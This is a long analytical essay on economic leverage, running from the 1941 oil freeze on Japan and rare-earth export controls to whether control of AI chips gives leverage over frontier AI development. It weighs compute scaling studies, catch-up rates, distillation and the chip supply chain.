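The lenient policy of 1914 also has a simpler explanation. The Board of Trade had argued that neutral merchants would take over any trade Britain gave up, so a ban would hurt only Britain. But Britain generally banned finished goods before raw materials, even though neutrals could have carried either as easily. This order is better evidence that officials were thinking about conversion time. Planners considering economic pressure on Canton in 1926 also noted that stopping cotton textiles would usually be useful only if it lasted about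 two years.

### Oil and Japan

Before July 1941, Japan got about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and produced very little itself. That month, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japanese assets. Japan then needed American permission to pay for oil, and officials in Washington did not give it. Historians disagree about whether President Roosevelt intended a complete stoppage. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also froze Japanese assets.

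At the end of July Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that Japan's oil would last two years, or a year and a half if it went to war. In October he told a conference of military and civilian leaders that the navy was consuming 400 tons an hour. At that rate, a month of negotiation cost the navy

400 × 24 × 30 = 288,000 tons

and each month left it with less oil for a war.

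By the usual tests, the threat was strong. Japan could not replace the oil, while the United States lost only some export earnings. But the Americans wanted Japan to withdraw from China, where its army had been fighting for four years, and the army refused. The Dutch East Indies produced about 8 million tons of oil a year, more than Japan used, and had weak defences. In December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and began its conquest of South-East Asia.

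A simple example shows how a strong threat can have this result. Suppose Japan's leaders rate the harm from yielding at 60, the expected harm from war at 50, and the harm from continued peace with American oil at 10. They would choose peace. The freeze raises the harm from peace to 100, because the fleet will run out of fuel. Yielding now looks much better than continued peace, as the Americans intended, but war still looks better than yielding. To succeed, the Americans would have had to make war look worse or ask for less.

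Japan's leaders also had reasons for war unrelated to the freeze. German victories had left the European colonies in South-East Asia poorly protected, and the warships Congress authorised in 1940 would eventually outnumber the Japanese fleet. The freeze probably affected when Japan attacked more than whether it wanted an empire there. Japan captured the oilfields in early 1942, but American forces sank so many of its tankers that almost no oil was reaching it by 1945.

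### Fear of a blockade

Germany's leaders began preparing for a blockade long before the Second World War. They remembered the hunger and unrest of 1918 and tried to make the country self-sufficient in iron ore, oil and rubber. They could not do the same for food. Harrison and Voth describe how this encouraged Germany's leaders to plan to conquer land to the east, whose surplus grain would feed Germans during the war.

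W. N. Medlicott, the official British historian of the blockade, concluded that "the fear of blockade may have been more important than the blockade itself" in causing Germany's defeat. He thought this fear had helped draw Germany into invading the Soviet Union and fighting a war on two fronts. Nobody can measure how much the fear contributed. Hitler had wanted territory in the east for ideological reasons since the 1920s, and might have invaded even if Germany had been able to feed itself.

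The conquests also brought in much less than German planners expected. Harrison and Voth cite an estimate that occupied and dependent Europe contributed 93.6 billion Reichsmarks to the German war economy, only 9.3 billion of it from the occupied east. The east was far more important as a source of forced labour. Germany had gone to war partly to secure supplies, but it got most of them from western countries it had already occupied.

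Britain could hardly have calmed this fear with a promise, since Germany would not have trusted Britain to leave its navy idle in a war. A country can therefore provoke others by being able to cut them off, even if it has not threatened to do so.

### Russian railways and July 1914

Before the First World War, Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east before Russia could assemble its full army. The plan depended on Russia's railways being slow, an advantage Germany expected to lose. In 1913 France agreed to lend Russia up to 500 million francs a year for five years to build railways, on condition that they included lines needed for a war against Germany. Russia was also enlarging its army under a programme due to finish around 1917.

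According to a later account by Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, Helmuth von Moltke told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years. Moltke, the German chief of staff and nephew of the general who had besieged Paris, wanted Germany to fight a preventive war while it could still win.

A shrinking advantage makes an early war attractive only if the country expects to fight anyway. Suppose victory is worth 100 and any war costs 30. Germany has a 60 per cent chance of winning now and a 40 per cent chance in three years. War now is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30, and war later is worth 10. If lasting peace is worth 35 and the probability of a later war is r, waiting is worth

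10r + 35(1 − r) = 35 − 25r

which is less than 30 only if r is above 0.2. A government that thought a later war unlikely would wait, even though its chances of winning were getting worse.

The historian David Stevenson, who has studied the pre-war railway race, considers Russia's programme one reason German leaders were readier to accept war in the summer of 1914. Other historians doubt that it mattered much. German generals had argued for early wars before, and the government had not followed their advice. Fritz Fischer thought German leaders wanted to expand their power and used the Russian danger largely to justify it. Andreas Hillgruber thought the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was taking a calculated risk in the hope of a diplomatic victory.

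The railways can help explain why German commanders preferred to fight in 1914 rather than 1917, but not why they thought a war with Russia was coming. In the example, that belief determines whether Germany fights. The Germans also expected Russia to move more slowly than it did. Russian troops invaded East Prussia in mid-August 1914, well before Germany could have defeated France.

### Rare earths in 2010

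Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small quantities, especially in the strong magnets of electric motors. Akimitsu gives rare earth processing, which China dominates, a concentration index of 8,100 by country, the square of a 90 per cent share. The deposits are more widely spread, so other countries could reduce China's share by building refineries, although this would take years.

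On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near islands that both countries claim, and Japan arrested the trawler's captain. About two weeks later, traders reported that Chinese customs officials were blocking shipments of rare earths to Japan. China denied imposing an embargo. Japan released the captain on 24 September, within days of the first reports.

The evidence that this was successful coercion is weak, despite appearances. Scholars who later examined Japanese import data found no clear sign of a complete embargo. China had also cut its worldwide export quota by about 40 per cent that summer, before the collision, so some of the shortage was unrelated to the captain. China also pressured Japan in other ways, such as by detaining four Japanese employees of a construction company. Japanese manufacturers had stocks, and a halt of a few days could not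 have stopped many factories.

The episode had a larger effect on prices and investment. By the middle of 2011 some rare earths cost more than ten times as much as before. Manufacturers redesigned products to use less of them, and Japan put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company. Over the following decade Japan reduced China's share of its rare earth supply from about 90 to about 60 per cent. But prices fell again, and in 2015 Molycorp, the main American producer, went bankrupt. Investors in new mines therefore had to worry about cheap Chinese supply as well as interruptions to it.

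### Rare earths since 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on imports from most countries, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Officials issued the licences slowly, and in May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week, Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan, and European suppliers shut several production lines. China lost little, since it earned only a few billion dollars a year from these exports.

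The American concessions are harder to attribute. In May the two governments agreed to suspend most of their new tariffs for 90 days. The American rate on Chinese goods fell from 145 to 30 per cent, but the higher rate had also been hurting American importers and alarming investors. When magnets remained scarce, the United States restricted exports of chip-design software, aircraft-engine parts and ethane to China. In June China promised to speed up the licences, and the United States agreed to lift these restrictions, giving up only what it had imposed a few weeks before. The clearest Chinese gain came in July, when the United States again allowed Nvidia to sell a restricted chip to China and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to the magnet agreement.

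On 9 October China announced much broader rules, shortly after the United States had extended its own export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Foreign companies would need China's permission to export many goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. He and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on a truce when they met in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended its ownership rule and halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl.

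China's licensing system serves all three aims. Officials can refuse foreign arms makers, slow deliveries during a dispute, and approve civilian buyers with conditions. Applicants must also say what they will make and who will use it, which gives China some of the information that Farrell and Newman associate with a hub.

Japan's Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify Japanese military action, and she refused to withdraw the remark. In January 2026 China used its export controls to ban sales of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces and to anyone else who would strengthen them. Yielding would have hurt Takaichi far more than releasing a fishing captain had hurt the government in 2010, and Japan had spent the years since then finding other suppliers.

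New production is growing from a very low level. Lynas began separating dysprosium, one of the scarcest heavy rare earths, in Malaysia in May 2025. In July the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, the owner of the main American mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The guarantee protects the company from the kind of fall in prices that ruined Molycorp. MP plans to reach a capacity of 10,000 tons of magnets a year, partly through a factory due to start up in 2028. The world already makes more than 200,000 tons a year, mostly in China.

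The suspension Trump and Xi agreed on was to last until 10 November 2026, more than a year before that factory could open. It also left in place the licence requirements China had imposed in April 2025, so China could still slow deliveries of the most important magnets without breaking the truce.

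## Whether compute limits who can build advanced AI

The United States and its allies have a position in AI chips rather like China's in rare earths. The argument that this gives them leverage over AI development has four premises:

1. Compute limits who reaches the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given date.
2. Someone can control the supply of compute.
3. Denial reaches its target, so that the developer in question really has less compute.
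4. Denial obtains something worth having.

These premises are the four conditions for leverage, grouped slightly differently. One premise covers both whether compute limits developers and whether they can replace it in time, because better methods reduce the compute they need. Two premises cover whether the holder can withhold compute, because a government may control every chip factory and still fail to stop smugglers. But controlling chip production gives little leverage if compute doesn't limit developers.

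### Compute and capability

Developers have trained successive generations of models with far more compute, and the models have become far more capable. But developers also improved their methods and data at the same time, so the growth in compute may not explain all the progress. Progress over several years is also hard to measure, because models soon score almost full marks on most tests.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale by comparing their scores on 38 overlapping tests. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, rates 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5, from 2025, rates 2.65. The best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year. They describe a model's capability as

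capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Llama, a series of models from the American company Meta, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds

0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 units

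At the frontier, b rose by about 0.30 a year. That leaves 0.25 units a year for compute to explain, which would require compute to grow about 4.5 times each year. Compute actually grew at a similar rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate of 4.1 times a year for notable models.

On these figures, methods and data contributed slightly more to progress than compute did. But the split is uncertain because k varied from 0.12 to 0.20 between the Llama generations. If k is 0.12, methods and data account for nearly three-quarters of the progress.

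Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute a larger role. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They calculated each model's training compute as

6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. They then fitted the equation

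ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. If a model scores 50 per cent, another trained by the same developer in the same period with ten times the compute should score about 69 per cent. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is whatever lets one company consistently get more from its compute than another.

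Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute explains only 32 per cent of the differences in performance across all 809 models, but 80 to 90 per cent at the frontier. Their main comparison is between the best models at the start and end of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 per cent. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, methods that spread across the industry 0.7, and the difference between the two companies 0.3. These contributions add up to more than 2.5 because GPT-4.5 made relatively poor use of its compute, which made the remainder negative.

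The frontier figure should be discounted somewhat. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, but this relies on an outside estimate because OpenAI has not published the number. Leaving out all such estimates did not change the general result. The slope of 0.79 is a bigger problem because it comes from a sample with many small models. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, the slope was only 0.47. At that slope, 5,000 times the compute adds about 1.7 to the log-odds, or two-thirds of the rise. Companies that bought more compute probably also hired more people and paid for better data, so some of the effect attributed to compute may come from those instead.

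The sample also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because there were no data on the compute they use to do this. Yet according to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier in the year after October 2024 was a reasoning model. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models to the sample, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor.

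Both studies imply that a developer with 2023 levels of compute could not have built the best model of 2025 with the methods available at the time, but they don't rule out such a developer building it later. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score a modest 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50 during the period.

### Catching up on a tenth of the compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If the compute needed for a certain capability falls by a factor of g each year, a developer with 1/R of the leader's compute can reach today's frontier after

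ln R / ln g years

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its level each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could reach that capability ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years, or 25 months, after the leader.

The threefold rate comes from an earlier study that Ho led in 2024, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of six, with a range from one to 50. At a rate of one, methods would not be improving and the developer would never catch up.

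The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. It tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a given level of performance and measures how quickly that minimum falls. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median across performance levels was a factor of 16 a year, while an average that gave more weight to levels with better data was about 60. Results for individual levels ranged from two to 30,000, so neither summary figure is very reliable.

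One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the high rates came from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute so inefficiently that anyone could later match them with far less. The author removed both models and found that the average fell to 44× per year while the median stayed at 16×, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on popular tests.

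*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of ten. As a simple check, it compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which is five years older. The two models took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on a well-known test of knowledge, which implies a rate of between two and five.

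| Annual fall in the compute needed | Source | Months to reach today's frontier on a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho's 2024 study | 25 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 15 |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 12 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 10 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 7 |

The higher rates describe how quickly others can match a capability once someone has shown it, often using the first model's outputs. The leader's own methods do not necessarily improve 60-fold in a year.

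The leader also keeps moving. Suppose its compute quadruples every year and everyone's methods improve threefold. Its effective compute, the actual amount multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, then grows by a factor of 12 a year. A follower that always has a tenth as much compute stays

ln 10 / ln 12 = 0.93 years

or 11 months behind. If the follower instead gets no more chips after today, its effective compute grows only threefold a year. It still reaches today's frontier in 25 months, but by then it is 25 months behind, and the leader has about 180 times its compute.

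Liang Wenfeng reportedly told DeepSeek's investors that the firm was 12 to 18 months behind, which is between these two figures. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much compute each has.

### Gains that need large scale

The calculation assumes that better methods help a small developer as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time, while a transformer can compare all the words in a passage at once.

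Researchers trained small LSTMs and transformers with varying amounts of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. If the gap kept widening at the same rate, an early transformer would have been 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2023.

A second change also mattered more at large scale. Developers had been building models that were too big for the amount of text they trained them on, and in 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked out a better balance. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Everything else they counted came to 2.6, so the total was about

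352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of this gain, measured in logarithms. At the small scale of the experiments, all known improvements combined produced a gain of less than 100-fold.

A developer with few chips can still benefit from using a transformer. But some of the yearly improvement in efficiency comes from using the same inventions at a larger scale, and a developer whose compute stays fixed misses that part. As developers scale up, a modern transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year even without new inventions, though its advantage over an ordinary transformer does not grow.

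The total efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues found averages 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute would take 37 months to catch up, and might need longer if its number of chips is fixed.

The evidence for this is thin. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, but the conclusions are about models trained with around 10²². Epoch AI doubts that the results can be extrapolated that far. It also observes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation than scale.

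### Researchers in place of chips

A laboratory short of chips could hire more researchers to look for better methods, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their 27 observations each covered one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

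The first specification assumes that research depends on the number of researchers and the total compute available for experiments. It gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that researchers can replace compute quite easily. The second specification replaces total compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, and it gives an elasticity of −0.10. The true elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace these experiments at all.

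A simple example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and a laboratory starts using four times as much research compute per researcher. Its use has risen much faster than the price has fallen, and the elasticity is

ln 4 / ln 2 = 2

But suppose the laboratory's largest model now takes four times as much compute to train. A full-size experiment then costs 4 × ½ = 2 times as much as before, and the laboratory still runs the same number per researcher, so the elasticity is zero.

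The question is therefore whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the specifications, and their data could not show which is right. They had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong".

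Other evidence gives some support to the second answer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". However, the laboratories behind many of these advances had plenty of compute and little reason to look for ideas that could do without it, so a laboratory with few chips might search differently.

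Whether compute limits who can build advanced AI was still an open question in October 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI systems taking over research from people, but leaves the effect of compute shortages to later work.

If AI systems take over much of the research, hiring more people will do less to make up for a shortage of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of artificial researchers equals the effective compute available for running them, divided by the compute each one needs. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips would have a tenth as many artificial researchers and could run fewer experiments.

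### Copying the results

An army cannot copy shells and must replace the ones it fires, but the owner of a trained model can use it any number of times, and others can learn from its output.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher supplies worked answers, so the student doesn't have to learn everything from raw text. Developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Such figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher, which the student's developer may not have had to pay for.

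In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models without permission to improve their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month in a letter to a committee of Congress, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September the American government accused six Chinese companies of this practice, known as distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and says it made development much faster and lowered costs. China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's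 *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Nobody has published a measurement of how much the Chinese models gained from distillation. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial" but could not quantify them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not show how important distillation is to Chinese AI in general. The American companies also have a commercial interest in people believing that their rivals depend on them.

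Distillation on the scale the American agencies describe could teach a model better ways to reason or write code, but could hardly replace its pre-training. The agencies refer to billions of tokens, while developers train large language models on trillions. Klein likewise thought distillation mainly copied the results of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. He added that advanced chips still "very much matter".

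Companies outside China also copy models. The South China Morning Post, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the American company Thinking Machines had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

Published weights save even more compute. Many leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights, so a company with enough chips to run such a model does not have to train one. It can also adapt the model for its own purposes with a small fraction of the original training compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep their best models' weights private, so a company that relies on published weights usually gets a model less capable than the best ones.

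Neither method lets a developer lead for long, because someone else has to train the stronger model first. The Soviet Union had the same problem when it copied IBM's computers, since each copy went into production years after the original. But an old model can still be useful or dangerous. A government that wants to stay ahead can tolerate copying that leaves its rivals a year behind. If it wants to keep a particular capability from them permanently, though, withholding chips will probably only delay them.

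### Running a model

An army can break through with the supplies it has stockpiled, but needs daily deliveries to keep advancing. Similarly, a developer can train a model on chips rented for a few months, but needs chips every day to run it for customers and for its own research.

Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and its developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens. By the formula that Mertens and colleagues use, this takes

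6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, since the computer doesn't have to adjust the weights. An answer of 500 tokens therefore needs

2 × 10¹¹ × 500 = 10¹⁴ operations

A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, could do this in a quarter of a second. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, serving them would take 2 × 10²³ operations a day, and in 30 days would use as much compute as the entire training run. This would require about 5,800 such chips running constantly, and a real service would need more to handle its busiest hours.

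Reasoning models need far more compute to run because they write out long chains of thought before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improved models as much as ten times the pre-training compute would have, but made each answer much more expensive. If the answers in the example became ten times as long, the service would need 58,000 chips, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek reportedly has.

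A country without new chips might therefore obtain a very capable model and still be unable to offer it to most of its people and businesses. Distillation and published weights help much less with serving users, because running a model takes compute regardless of who trained it. A distilled model may be smaller and take less compute to run, but more chips will still be needed if the number of users grows or each user makes more requests.

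Running a model is easier to divide among chips than training it, because small groups of chips can each handle different questions. This makes it easier to use older chips or chips in several cities, so a shortage of the best chips may matter less for running models than a shortage of chips in general.

### Talent, data and electricity

Compute could also matter less than these studies suggest if something else limits developers first.

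Access to talented researchers may also limit who can build advanced AI. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, company-specific effects explain about 14 per cent of the differences in performance across all 809 models. Microsoft got as much from its compute as a typical small developer would have got from 60 times the amount. Talent probably doesn't explain all of this advantage, because Microsoft's models in the period studied included the small Phi series, which relied heavily on synthetic text written by other models, and the formula for training compute leaves out the compute used to produce that text.

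Given DeepSeek's good reputation, its estimated advantage over small developers was surprisingly small, at 2.3 times, and too imprecise to distinguish from no advantage. But even within one company, some models were 40 times as efficient as others, so a company's average is a poor guide to its best work. Skilled staff can clearly reduce how much compute a developer needs, but the study gives less reason to think they could make up for a 5,000-fold difference.

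The effects of data and compute are hard to separate because developers normally use extra compute partly to train on more text. Under the balance that DeepMind's researchers recommended, a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model with about ten times as many weights on about ten times as much text. Some of the gains that the studies attribute to compute therefore come from more data. If developers run out of good public text, they will all face the same limit, and those with the most chips will lose some of their advantage.

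Developers can partly overcome a shortage of data by using compute to make more. Models can write synthetic text or attempt problems with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI thinks better data may be behind most of the recent gains in efficiency, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Much of this money pays for human work and custom tasks, which developers can buy without more chips. Better data is one of the most promising ways to make up for a lack of compute, though producing it often takes compute too.

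Electricity is a more immediate limit for some companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a late 2025 interview that he was short of powered buildings to put chips in, rather than chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips that each draw 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, but has only 90 megawatts of power. It can run only 60,000 of them, and buying more would not help until it had more electricity.

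How much leverage an input provides depends on what limits the targeted developer. American companies may be waiting for power stations while Chinese companies wait for chips. In that case, withholding chips would still hurt the Chinese companies. A country with plentiful electricity has some protection because it can run older, less efficient chips. If these use three times as much electricity for the same work, the country could replace a 100-megawatt data centre with 300 megawatts of older equipment. It would still have to obtain a much larger number of chips.

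## Who controls the supply of AI chips

Even if compute limits AI developers, a government can use that limit as leverage only if it controls the chip supply. No government controls all of it. American, Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies dominate different steps of production, and the United States can restrict most of them through its export laws. China depends on some of these companies but is building its own supply chain, which in 2026 produced far fewer chips than Chinese developers wanted.

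### From design to data centre

An Nvidia chip begins as a computer file in which engineers lay out tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. Three firms sell 74 per cent of the design software, according to Akimitsu, and one firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86 per cent of AI chips. But Nvidia owns no chip factory, and other companies with good engineers, such as Google and Huawei, also design AI chips.

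A lithography machine then prints the design onto a silicon disc, or wafer, one layer at a time, by projecting each pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has about a fourteenth the wavelength of the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light used in the previous generation of machines. Only ASML makes EUV machines. Sastry and colleagues note that the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

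TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced processors by printing and etching circuits on silicon wafers. This takes hundreds of steps and about three months. TSMC then cuts each wafer into dies, pieces of silicon that each carry one circuit.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory dies so that data can travel through many connections at once. Suppose a model's weights take up 100 gigabytes. The chip must read all of them to produce one token, which takes a fortieth of a second at 4,000 gigabytes a second. The chip therefore can't give any one user more than 40 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is, although it can work on many users' answers during the same reading. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make essentially all the HBM on the world market.

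The next step is packaging, which joins the processor dies and the memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. TSMC also does most of the packaging, using a process it calls CoWoS. Server manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then mount the finished chips on boards, often eight to a server. Plenty of companies can do this assembly work.

Finally, data centre operators install the servers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud businesses and also develop AI models. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that such companies can reserve scarce processors for themselves while competing with their own cloud customers.

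### How reliable the concentration figures are

Akimitsu scores several of these steps on the concentration index, where 10,000 means a single supplier:

| Step | Share of the largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Design software | Three firms together, 74% | 2,030 |
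| Cloud services | Three firms together, 63% | 1,410 |

The lithography figure is the most certain, because nobody disputes that ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. But it covers only EUV. Factories can print fairly advanced chips with DUV machines, which Japanese companies also make, so a score of 10,000 overstates ASML's control over chipmaking.

Most of the other figures come from market analysts, not audited counts. The memory score matches shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent, which change from quarter to quarter. The packaging score is 90 squared, and the 90 per cent share depends on which rival processes one considers equivalent to TSMC's. The cloud figure is the weakest because it uses revenue as a stand-in for computing capacity. That revenue includes ordinary storage and web hosting, and does not reflect the chips that companies such as Meta buy for their own use.

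Akimitsu also reports that Taiwan has 92 per cent of the production of the most advanced logic chips. That figure comes from a 2021 study and is probably too high now that TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona. Sastry and colleagues give TSMC about 90 per cent of a similar market in 2020, but they count only factories that make chips for outside customers, which leaves out companies that make their own processors.

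The index also doesn't show which step limits production. Memory is far less concentrated than lithography, yet it was in short supply throughout 2026. *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (2026), a paper on computer memory, reports that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so a manufacturer that switches wafers to HBM gives up about three bits of ordinary memory for every bit of HBM it gains. The paper cites industry forecasts that supply will stay tight through 2027 and perhaps into 2028. During a shortage, a seller also loses less revenue by refusing a customer, because another will buy the same supply.

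### How American law covers foreign factories

A government can forbid exports from its own territory. The United States also claims authority over many goods that foreign companies make abroad, mainly through two rules.

Under one rule, a seller needs American permission to export a foreign product if controlled American parts and software make up more than a certain share of its value. The threshold is usually 25 per cent for goods going to China, but it is lower or zero for some products.

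The foreign direct product rule covers even goods with no American parts. Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes a processor for a Chinese company, using American machines to etch the wafers and a design made with American software. If the product or the buyer is on the relevant American list, the factory needs a licence from the US Department of Commerce, even if the chip never enters the United States. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, so the rule can cover almost the entire industry.

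A foreign company could ignore the order, but the United States can fine it and stop American firms from dealing with it. A chip factory would then lose the engineers, spare parts and software updates that keep its machines running. ASML is similarly exposed because it builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

The threat works only while these companies need American technology more than they need the forbidden customer. Each use of the rule gives them a reason to replace American parts. The threat also has little effect on a Chinese factory that already has its machines and no longer expects American help.

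### Suppliers with interests of their own

Much of the harm from a cut-off would fall on the allied governments and companies. China has been one of ASML's largest markets. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China, which depend on American machines and therefore on American permission. Many people in Taiwan think the world's need for TSMC helps protect the island from attack, so they have reason to worry when TSMC builds factories elsewhere.

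The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and could refuse to follow an American policy it disliked. Germany could also interfere, because the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors in EUV machines. The United States had a similar problem with its CoCom allies during the Cold War. Its position is stronger now because it can threaten the companies directly, but the allies could stop cooperating if it uses that threat too often.

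China also has leverage through materials used earlier in the supply chain. It produces nearly all the world's gallium and, by Akimitsu's figures, 87 per cent of the silicon metal and 79 per cent of the tungsten. It has already restricted exports of gallium and rare earths. But AI processors are made of silicon, and gallium goes mainly into power supplies, radio equipment and lasers. A gallium shortage would therefore threaten the equipment around the processor more than the processor itself.

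Tungsten forms tiny electrical contacts in the processor. Akimitsu considers it one of the materials for which there is no quick way around a lost supply, which is true for heavy users such as toolmakers. But other countries still produce about 18,000 tonnes a year, and chipmakers need only a small part of that and could easily outbid most other buyers. They would mainly have to make sure that the companies that purify their tungsten could change suppliers in time.

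China's share of these materials comes mostly from building refineries. It refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt but holds 1.3 per cent of the reserves. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all once produced gallium and stopped when cheaper Chinese gallium came onto the market. Chipmaking is also concentrated for man-made reasons, so China can try to build its own chip factories, just as other countries can try to build refineries. Chipmaking is much harder to copy, though, because the machines are more complicated than those in a gallium plant.

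### Four properties of compute

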